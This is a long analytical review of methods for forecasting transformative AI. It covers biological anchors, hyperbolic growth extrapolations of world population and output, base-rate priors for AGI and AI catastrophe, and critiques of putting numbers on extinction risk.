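Experienced forecasters did worse than Cotra on spending. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, people with strong forecasting records expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024. By 2023, according to Hadshar, a training run had already cost more than that. The forecasters' predictions for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending would double only every 8.4 years. Using their answers in Cotra's model would have given a median date of about 2090. They were closer than Cotra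 on efficiency, with a halving time of 1.6 years, though they were asked a narrower question about image classification.

### Cotra's revision and a rerun with new data

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her median for transformative AI to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The largest change was a lower threshold. She had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Now she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI could soon automate the rest of science. This narrower job should need a smaller model, and she also gave more weight to short horizons because researchers can check many improvements to AI quickly. She corrected the starting price of hardware and allowed for investment that rises as AI becomes profitable.

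One new result, the Chinchilla scaling law, implied a later date instead. Her original report had assumed that the data a network needs grows with the 0.8 power of its size, but under the Chinchilla law it grows in direct proportion. A brain-sized network would therefore need more data and computation than she had thought. A commenter objected that finding a more efficient way to train models should hardly push the date back. It does so in her model only because she bases the size of the network on the size of the brain.

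Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model added AI's own contribution to research. It forecast when AI would be able to do essentially all the tasks that people were paid for in 2020. Crox reran it with newer figures and changed both the growth rates and the threshold:

| Change to Davidson's model | AI can do all economic tasks by |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | late 2034 |
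| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Allowing for growth to slow as training becomes more expensive, Crox settled on about 2030.

Alexander cites this rerun as evidence that Cotra's approach would have given a date close to current estimates if she had used the right growth rates. That is only partly true, because correcting the growth rates alone brings the date forward to late 2034. Getting to 2030 also requires lowering the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. When Crox made each change separately, lowering the threshold had the larger effect. So the retrospective supports using trends more strongly than it supports the brain comparison.

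### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for warning about AI's dangers, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a December 2021 dialogue that begins with Moravec's forecast and continues to Cotra's. He mainly objects that brains and trained networks use computation so differently that the amount one uses puts no useful limit on the amount the other needs. By analogy, a pigeon and an aeroplane both use energy to fly, but nobody could have predicted the date of the first aeroplane by working out when engines would match a pigeon's muscles.

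Yudkowsky also argued that a steady rate of improvement cannot represent the discovery of new approaches. If methods double in efficiency every 2.5 years, they become 64 times as efficient in 15 years. Researchers in 2021 should then have been able to match the results of deep learning using techniques from 2006 and 64 times the computation, but nobody thought they could. He expected such discoveries to bring AI sooner than Cotra's median, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because researchers would replace it with something better.

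Alexander answers that no such replacement has appeared. Models improved mainly because developers built huge data centres and gradually improved their methods, much as Cotra had assumed. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) replies that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much as the one before. Cotra's model had no variable for the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer. Still, reasoning models were a much smaller change than deep learning, and the trend in compute remained informative after they appeared.

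The same essay says that Yudkowsky's forecast beat Cotra's. He seems to have been right that 2050 was too late, since Sarma and colleagues report that models based on compute now have central estimates in the 2030s. But a forecast of "well before 2050" is much easier to get right than a full set of probabilities, and neither forecast has reached its date. Cotra's inputs were specific enough for people to score them within five years.

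### An unknown height on the chart

Even perfect trends would not answer the objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* that nobody knows which level of computing power matters. Improvements in methods also keep lowering that level.

Karnofsky considered instead extending a trend in how impressive AI is, but researchers disagree too much about which systems are impressive. AI could also progress from matching insects to matching mice and then monkeys, and so might show few signs of being able to do science until shortly before it could. The comparison with the brain at least gives a reason to look further ahead than today's abilities suggest.

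Cotra handled the uncertainty by averaging over many possible thresholds. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) notes that her distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, which would take about 50 years to cross at the growth rate in the example. Alexander defends the average by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out. The most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same dates on its own. *Contra Alexander's half defence* responds that averaging hides the problem, because a method that produces absurd estimates at both ends gives little reason to trust the estimates in the middle.

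The cancellation shows that the median hardly depends on the nematodes, but it doesn't protect against an error that the anchors share. Every anchor except evolution uses the same estimate of how fast the brain computes, and together they carry 80% of the weight. If that estimate were 1,000 times too high, most of the distribution would move by about eight years in the same direction. That error would be tolerable. It would be much worse if some ability required a discovery that no amount of computation with existing methods could replace, because then there would be no threshold to find.

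Cotra also assumed fixed rates for efficiency and hardware prices. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research whom Alexander quotes, argued in 2022 that this made the model overconfident because those rates were uncertain. He turned out to be right. According to Alexander, the model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that is now the median forecast.

The best defence of the model is that other people could find its errors and correct them one at a time. Cotra published it as a Python program with parameters that anyone could change, so Hadshar could test other forecasters' inputs and critics could identify efficiency as the weak point. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* later used the energy that animals consume to estimate an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for evolution's computation. This is a fifth of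 Cotra's figure and would move the evolution anchor's date by only two or three years.

Most of these corrections improve the trends or the arithmetic. There is hardly any data for correcting the threshold, although each new model that doesn't transform the world makes a low threshold less likely. Crox tried to base the threshold more on observation. He judged that the best AI of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and adopted Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% requires a millionfold increase in effective compute. Researchers can check the 2.5% against how people use AI at work, but the millionfold gap is still a guess. Davidson based it on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

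## Extrapolating world population and output to a date of explosion

Cotra's forecast depended on a guessed threshold for computing power. Other forecasters use no data on AI and instead extrapolate world population and output. Over the last 12,000 years, both have tended to grow faster as they got larger. A curve that grows this way can reach infinity on a definite date. One such extrapolation put that date at 13 November 2026, which has now passed.

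### The population forecast of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, took 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. In most species, crowding slows growth. They supposed that humans differ because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population grows faster:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants. Solving the equation and fitting it by least squares gave

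N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year, and 2026.87 corresponds to 13 November 2026. Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling would take about 33 years and the one after that about 17. Like the steepening curve in *AI 2027*, this curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The formula fit the data very well, with a typical error of about 7%, and the stated uncertainty in the date was 5.5 years either way. Von Foerster's team also claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These are weak out-of-sample tests, because the team already knew the later data when it proposed the formula. The team also said the forecast reached only 4% beyond the last observation. That is true in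 calendar years, but on the fitted curve the population doubled fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958.

David Roodman, an economist who worked at Open Philanthropy, reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which was only 1.7% in 1968, so the population was then growing faster than the forecast required. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, when the formula required growth of 3% a year. For 2020 the formula gives 27 billion people, but there were about 7.8 billion. Anyone who checked only the size of the population would have thought the forecast was succeeding for 34 years, although the growth rate had started to fall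 after eight.

The cause was a fall in births, from 4.97 per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). One explanation it cites is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Von Foerster and colleagues had urged governments to bring the average family down to just over two children, and their forecast was explicitly conditional on growth continuing as before. Roodman thinks they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke. Even so, the growth pattern they extrapolated had fitted two thousand years of data, and it stopped holding within a decade of publication.

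### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman applied the same idea to world output, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BC with $1.6 billion a year, or 4 million people living on $400 each, and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion, all in 1990 dollars. Without randomness, his model is roughly

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Y is output, and its growth rate is sY^B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises with output, and the date of explosion follows in three steps:

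1. Put everything involving Y on one side: Y^(−1−B) dY = s dt.
2. Integrate from the starting output Y₀: Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − sBt.
3. The right side falls to zero at t = Y₀^(−B)/(sB). The left side can be zero only if Y is infinite.

B should be above zero if people can share ideas without using them up. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well raises output to four units. Four times as much output pays for four times as much investment, so in the next generation each input triples from two units to six, and output rises to 36.

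To represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions, Roodman added a random term:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

δ is a steady gain or loss, such as the loss of forgotten knowledge. dW is a tiny step of a random walk, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Each shock changes Y and therefore all later growth, as in the random walks that Farmer and Lafond used for costs. Among 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BC, one explodes by 3000 BC and others have still not exploded by AD 5000. Roodman chose the square-root term because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history was.

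With B estimated at 0.55, the median date of explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible rather than certain, but the estimated chance of no explosion ever was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That estimate accounts for bad luck but assumes that the equation is correct.

A simple calculation suggests that the extrapolation was already off by 2019. Since sY₀^B is the starting growth rate g, the time to infinity without randomness is 1/(Bg). For that time to be 28 years with B at 0.55, g must be about 6.5% a year. But output had taken 19 years to double, a growth rate of about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same formula gives 2069.

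Roodman's own out-of-sample tests, run from successive dates, are more thorough. If the model were right, actual outcomes would be scattered evenly across the range of simulated ones. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The outcomes for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though each new fit included the growth before it. The four outcomes since 1990 were all low in the simulated range. So the model underestimated growth during the industrial revolution and then overestimated recent growth. Structural breaks produce long runs of errors like these.

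*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) puts the later break at around 1955. It plots the reciprocal of output, which should fall in a straight line if B is 1. The points follow such a line from AD 1000 until about 1955, and growth since then has been roughly exponential. Unlike Roodman, the paper finds no break at the industrial revolution.

The forecast date has also moved. Fitted to data up to 2000, Roodman's model gives a median explosion date of 2031. Adding data up to 2019 delays it by 16 years, to 2047. With historical estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022. A reissue of the paper, posted in May 2026, still gives 2047. Unless growth has sharply accelerated since 2019, fitting the model to newer data would probably give a later date.

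### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

The same history can look like a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted world output since 2 million BC with three exponentials and a formula that lets each give way to the next suddenly or gradually:

| Growth mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
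| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The modes had an average error of 1.7%. The best hyperbola, the type of curve used in the 1960 forecast, had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison gives the modes an advantage because Hanson's formula has many more parameters to adjust.

To forecast a fourth mode, he assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as earlier modes had. He used the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting, and hunting grew about 150 times as fast. Farming grew about 250 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 140 times as fast as farming. Dividing 6.3 years by these numbers gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The final version of the paper, from December 2000, gives a doubling time of days instead.

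The timing was much less clear. Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would last until output had grown as much as it did under an earlier mode. His preferred formula then put the next transition in 1976 or 1996, both already past. A plain sum of four exponentials gave 1963, 2032 or 2066, or 2162 if he counted brain growth. Three ratios are fewer than the five observations Armstrong asks for, and one of them compares an economy with the size of animals' brains.

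Roodman's model implies that growth should already be speeding up, so each decade without acceleration counts against it. Hanson's model allows growth to stay steady for a long time and then jump within a few years. The new growth mode might first appear as a small, very fast-growing part of the economy that hardly affects the total. Neither model predicts that growth will settle at 2% or 3% a year. Roodman notes that if the modes kept arriving at this accelerating pace, they would also lead to a singularity.

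Hanson's preferred formula has not done well since 2000 either. It implies that the farming and industrial parts were equal in 2020, so growth that year should have been the average of their two rates, or 5.5%. At that rate, doubling takes 12.6 years, but the actual doubling time was 19 years.

### How much the ancient data can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel says he thinks the data before about 1500 are too poor to support the hyperbola. He concentrated on an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that the population growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to population. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly rose around the industrial revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older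 trend, and a single transition to faster growth explains the evidence at least as well as a hyperbola does.

A fairly small error in one early population estimate can make growth appear to accelerate. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Annual growth then clearly accelerated, from 0.037% in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for AD 1 was 255 million, growth was 0.042% and then 0.034%, and the acceleration disappears. That figure is 50% higher, easily within the uncertainty of 75% either way that one database used by Roodman gives for AD 1.

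Roodman checked whether errors in the early data mattered. Lowering all the figures, by most in the earliest periods, moved the median explosion date to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. But each check shifts every ancient figure in the same direction, so neither tests for an error in one period that is absent from the next, the kind that could create or hide an acceleration.

In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He thought discarding them removed only one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration, and also removed some evidence against it, because growth in that period was slower than a hyperbolic trend would imply. The better data after 1500 show growth speeding up over centuries, a pattern that three separate exponentials fit badly. Christiano could see why growth might jump when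 people began to produce food as well as find it, but he knew of no comparably simple reason for a jump at the industrial revolution.

He also objected that three exponentials have more parameters, so a good fit should count for less. Another commenter found this only mildly persuasive, because evidence about how similar systems grow could easily outweigh a preference for simplicity. Garfinkel's criticism seems right about the ancient data. Without those data, though, nobody can rule out continuous acceleration, and the choice between it and a series of exponentials depends mostly on what one already believes about the causes of growth. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, points out that even if the modern era began with a jump to a new growth mode, another jump may be possible.

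Garfinkel also tests a narrow claim, that growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. Roodman's estimate of B is only 0.55, but any B above zero still leads to infinity.

### From people to AI researchers

For most of the record, the output series is hardly independent of the population series. Until about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, and Roodman's early output figures are mainly population multiplied by $400 or a little more. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that population growth alone would have made output grow hyperbolically up to 1973. Both forecasts therefore relied on the same feedback loop, in which more people had more ideas, better ideas raised output, and more output supported more people.

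The last of these links broke when richer families began to have fewer children. Output kept growing because output per person rose, but the main cause of its acceleration was gone. When Roodman fitted his model to population instead of output, the median date of explosion moved to 2175. So the failure of the 1960 forecast is direct evidence against the output forecast, even though output has slowed much less.

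Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth in output per person in leading economies over the past 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that if new ideas get harder to find, the number of people looking for them has to grow exponentially just to keep growth constant. On that view, economists should expect the lack of acceleration since about 1880.

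AI could replace the broken link between output and population growth. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that it would let money produce more researchers, as food once produced more people. A company could spend its revenue on chips, run AI researchers on them, and use their discoveries to earn more revenue. Davidson finds that when AI can substitute for workers well enough, standard growth models typically predict explosive growth, which he defines as world output growing more than 30% a year.

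The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The limits to explosive growth*, objects that this result depends on a "knife edge". If returns to adding more machines and AI workers are even slightly diminishing, growth eventually slows to an ordinary rate; if they are slightly increasing, output goes to infinity. But steady growth has a similar problem, which economists also call a knife edge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that in the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, growth is exponential only if r is exactly 1. We cannot infer r for an economy run by AI from Roodman's B, because he estimated B from an economy in which people did the research.

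Even with a positive B, output could not actually become infinite, because discoveries take time to spread and the economy needs energy and materials. When Roodman simulated an economy that depletes its natural resources, output took off and then fell to zero. He takes the infinities as a sign that very fast growth or collapse is more likely than recent history suggests, and he considers AI the most plausible cause of an explosion.

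If AI restores the feedback, the timing will depend on when AI can do the work of researchers and how quickly companies can add more of it. The new feedback could run much faster than the old one, because copying a trained model takes very little time, while raising and educating a person takes decades. Roodman's output series contains no information about either question, and its median of 2047 does not take progress in machine learning into account. METR's measurements of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic cover only a few years, but they are relevant to the link that AI would have to restore.

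## Estimating the chance of an event that has never happened

Roodman and Hanson could fit curves to world output. A forecaster with no time series to extend can start from a base rate, the share of similar cases in which an event happened. Transformative AI has no past cases, so the forecaster has to take the base rate from something else, such as earlier inventions or unsolved research problems. The estimate depends heavily on which cases the forecaster picks.

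### One event, many base rates

A car insurer can group a driver with others in the same city, others of the same age, or owners of the same car model, and each group has a different accident rate. This is the reference class problem, in which one event belongs to many classes that give different probabilities. The insurer can largely solve it by checking which grouping best predicted last year's claims, but a forecaster can't run that check for an event that has never happened.

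In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky applies the problem to his own view that there is a 15–30% chance of this being the most important century in history. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky answers that this century is not a random one, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He is in effect choosing a narrower class, and someone has to decide how narrow it should be. If AI is instead classed with technologies that researchers are seriously trying to build, the chance looks much higher.

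### Seventy years of failed attempts

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to estimate those odds for AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has succeeded. He then asked what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036.

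The simplest answer uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Treat each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at the start that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the next attempt then has a chance of 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next k attempts all fail is

(n+1)/(n+2) × (n+2)/(n+3) × … × (n+k)/(n+k+1) = (n+1)/(n+k+1)

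because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of at least one success is therefore k/(n + k + 1). After 70 failed years, that gives 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten. Davidson was writing after 64 failures and had 16 years to go until 2036, so he got 16/81, or 20%.

He rejected this figure because the rule, applied in 1956 with no failures yet, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. If an attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years is 99%. After 70 years the length of an attempt hardly matters (840 failed months give 12.5% for the next decade), but the initial probability is still far too high.

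Davidson's remedy was to choose the first year's chance himself. If it is 1/N, and the forecaster learns from failures in the way he preferred, the formula becomes

chance of success = k/(N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To choose N, Davidson looked at four reference classes. The last column puts his numbers into the formula:

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
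|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |

He had the best data for the mathematical conjectures, but he doubted that solving one is much like building AGI. He thought ambitious technologies were the most relevant class, and he had a list of 11 that had succeeded, after a median of 75 years. Because the list left out fields that failed, he adjusted for them and settled on 1/300, which gives 4%. He called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

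For most choices of N, decades of failure to build AGI are strong evidence only against the view that AGI was easy. If the first year's chance was 1/300, then 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1/364. The failures therefore don't show that AGI must be far off, as people sometimes argue. In Davidson's framework, anyone who puts the chance by 2036 much below 5% must have expected from the start that the task would take centuries.

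Laplace's answer looks even less secure once we allow that AGI may be impossible to build. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave impossibility a 20% chance. By Laplace's rule, 64 straight failures had a 1 in 65 chance if AGI was possible, so they would raise the probability of impossibility from 20% to 94%. The forecast for AGI by 2036 would then be about 1% instead of 20%. With a first-year chance of 1/300, allowing for the same 20% chance of impossibility lowers the forecast only from 4.2% to 3.2%.

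### Counting researchers or computation

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as an attempt. He assumed this total was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole.

In effect, AI gets roughly 11/4.3, or 2.56, ordinary years of effort in every calendar year. The 64 years of failure become 164, and the 16 years to 2036 become 41. With N at 300, the formula gives 41/(300 + 164 + 41 − 1), or 8%, about twice the earlier figure. The extra failures lower the forecast, but the extra future attempts raise it by more when the chance of success on the first attempt was small.

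Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the compute of the largest training run as a trial. The probability averaged 11% across four calculations if spending on that run reached $100 million by 2036, and 20% if it reached $100 billion. According to an estimate Crox cites, a developer had already spent more than $100 million on GPT-4.5 by 2025. Three of the four calculations relied on biological anchors like Cotra's, so this version is less independent of her forecast than his other versions.

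His estimates for AGI by 2036 were:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High | High, if serious attempts began only in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| More research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| More compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Counting from a later date raises the forecast because it leaves out most of the failures. Davidson chose 2000 because that is roughly when someone could first afford as much computing power as a human brain has.

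He combined the versions using weights he chose by intuition, with 30% on each way of counting and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduced the weight of any version that had implied a high chance of AGI by 2020. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 summary, objects that AI research had no clear first attempt, and that no sensible probability could be given to one. Davidson replies that his results come from the inputs and don't require research to be a series of coin tosses. He also tried models in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, or many steps in order. These gave much lower probabilities in the early years, but after about 50 years their probabilities were within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is a fair defence,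 although the agreement depends on giving the models no information about how many steps remain.

A more serious limitation, as Davidson acknowledges, is that the method ignores information about progress in AI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI was still far from AGI. By 2026 it probably makes them too low. Models went from scoring 7% on MATH to solving open problems in mathematics, and his yearly count records this period as six more failures. With N at 300 and 70 failures, the method gives a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years. That figure is unsuitable as a forecast today, since Davidson meant his estimates as a starting point for people who would then add what they knew about AI.

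### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

The choice of class matters even more in estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. His estimates ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. The highest is nearly 1,700 times the lowest, whereas Davidson's high estimate for AGI by 2036 is 18 times his low one.

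These are his weighted averages for extinction risk over 50 years:

| Reference class | Average |
|---|---|
| Species wiped out when a far more intelligent one appears | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars, drugs and meat | 2.3% |
| Accidents with current AI systems | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and similar threats | 0.005% |

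The estimate still depends on other choices after a forecaster has picked a reference class. For the arrival of a more intelligent species, a forecaster could count the large animals that died out soon after humans reached their continent, or could average over many species and treat humans as a rare exception. Freitas-Groff's estimates within this class range from 0 to 67%. The estimate also depends on the type of average. The ordinary mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, but their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.1%. Switching from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean lowers his estimate for intelligent species from 6.7% to 0.5%.

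For inventions, the estimate depends on what counts as one case. No invention has caused human extinction, so he used a variant of Laplace's rule that gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n cases without an extinction. Counting 80 threatening inventions separately would give 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. Sorting the same 80 into seven categories and counting each category once would give 0.5/8, or about 6%. His own estimates for this class run from 0.61% to 6.33%.

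Critics call this sort of exercise "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a class that supports its view. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. People who worry most about AI, for example, tend to be thinking of what humans did to other animals. This helps explain a disagreement but does much less to settle it, because there is no record of outcomes that could show which class predicts best. He describes the work as rough and does not present his numbers as final.

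### The case against putting numbers on extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should give these estimates no weight. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and they think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

Past cases fail as a guide because of the reference class problem, which is that the estimate depends on which cases are treated as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the problem is worse for some events than for others. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin's next toss. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is accurate enough to set a price. Political events such as a country leaving the eurozone are harder to classify, but they still resemble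 other failed negotiations or abandoned treaties. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a good theory can make up for missing cases, and they give asteroid impacts as an example. No human has seen an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones. Because impact energy and frequency are related in a regular way, they can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests, combined with some physics, help to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters can therefore extrapolate to an unprecedented event if they understand both the trend and the threshold well. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the closest equivalent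 for AI, the comparison with the brain's computing power, rests on much weaker assumptions and does not address loss of control.

That leaves judgement. People often trust a forecaster with a good record even if the forecaster cannot explain a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record says little about rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster with one who is also perfect except for never going below 1%. On a common measure, the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

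1. The two forecasts differ only for events with a true probability below 1%, which are one event in 100.
2. For those events, the second forecaster's average extra penalty is 0.01²/3, or about 0.00003.
3. Over all events, the extra penalty is a hundredth of that, or about 0.0000003.

Luck changes the score on a single event by about 0.3, a million times the difference between the two people's expected scores. Telling them apart would take on the order of a trillion forecasts, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

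The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion that nobody could ever detect this kind of error is too strong. It assumes a test that mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability was one in a million, almost certainly none would happen. If the 1% forecasts were correct, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. So a test made up of rare events could expose a habit of exaggerating their probability. It would not show whether skill at forecasting floods or bank failures carries over to AI, which is the reference class problem again.

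### What the argument leaves standing

Narayanan and Kapoor do not extend their argument to forecasts of AI's capabilities. They think people can usefully predict benchmark scores and economic effects, because these forecasts can be checked often enough to show who is good at making them. The difficulty is in defining the outcome. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but success in exams on mathematics, physics and computer science counted as a match. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought policymakers could learn very little from a forecast that used such a narrow definition.

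Transformative AI has both problems, since forecasters have no past arrival to learn from and no agreed test for when it has happened.

Their objection is also specifically about public policy. They do not object in principle to putting probabilities on unique events, but they hold that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can examine. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which, as a commenter on the essay points out, is itself a confident claim about the same unknown risk.

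Defenders of these forecasts reply that policymakers will act on some view of the risk whether or not anyone writes it down, and that people understand words such as "negligible" very differently. Numbers also make it easier to find contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in 1,000 after a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and gives such an attack a 1% chance. Those answers can't all be right, because the attack alone contributes 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total.

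The defenders also value being able to watch a forecast change. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for forecasting wars, which have many precedents and visible preparations. For extinction from AI, numerical forecasts are easier to defend as clear than as accurate. People can use a precise number to state exactly what they believe, even when there is little reason to think the belief is correct.

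### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

If base rates are this uncertain, an alternative is to ask people who know the field. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950 to test how well that works. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

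Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect poor predictions, because research finds that experts do best on repeated problems with quick feedback, and people who predict the arrival of AI get almost no feedback. The predicted dates often differed by 50 years or more. The predictions also clustered, with 34% of those they classed as expert and 39% of the others putting AI 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death had little support, since only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

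Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explained the error, with their agreement, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, taking it to show who was an expert. An AI researcher who used a model could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three other people appeared in both groups. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had repeated the finding before Grace explained the error.

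Armstrong redid the comparison with the predictors sorted by occupation:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

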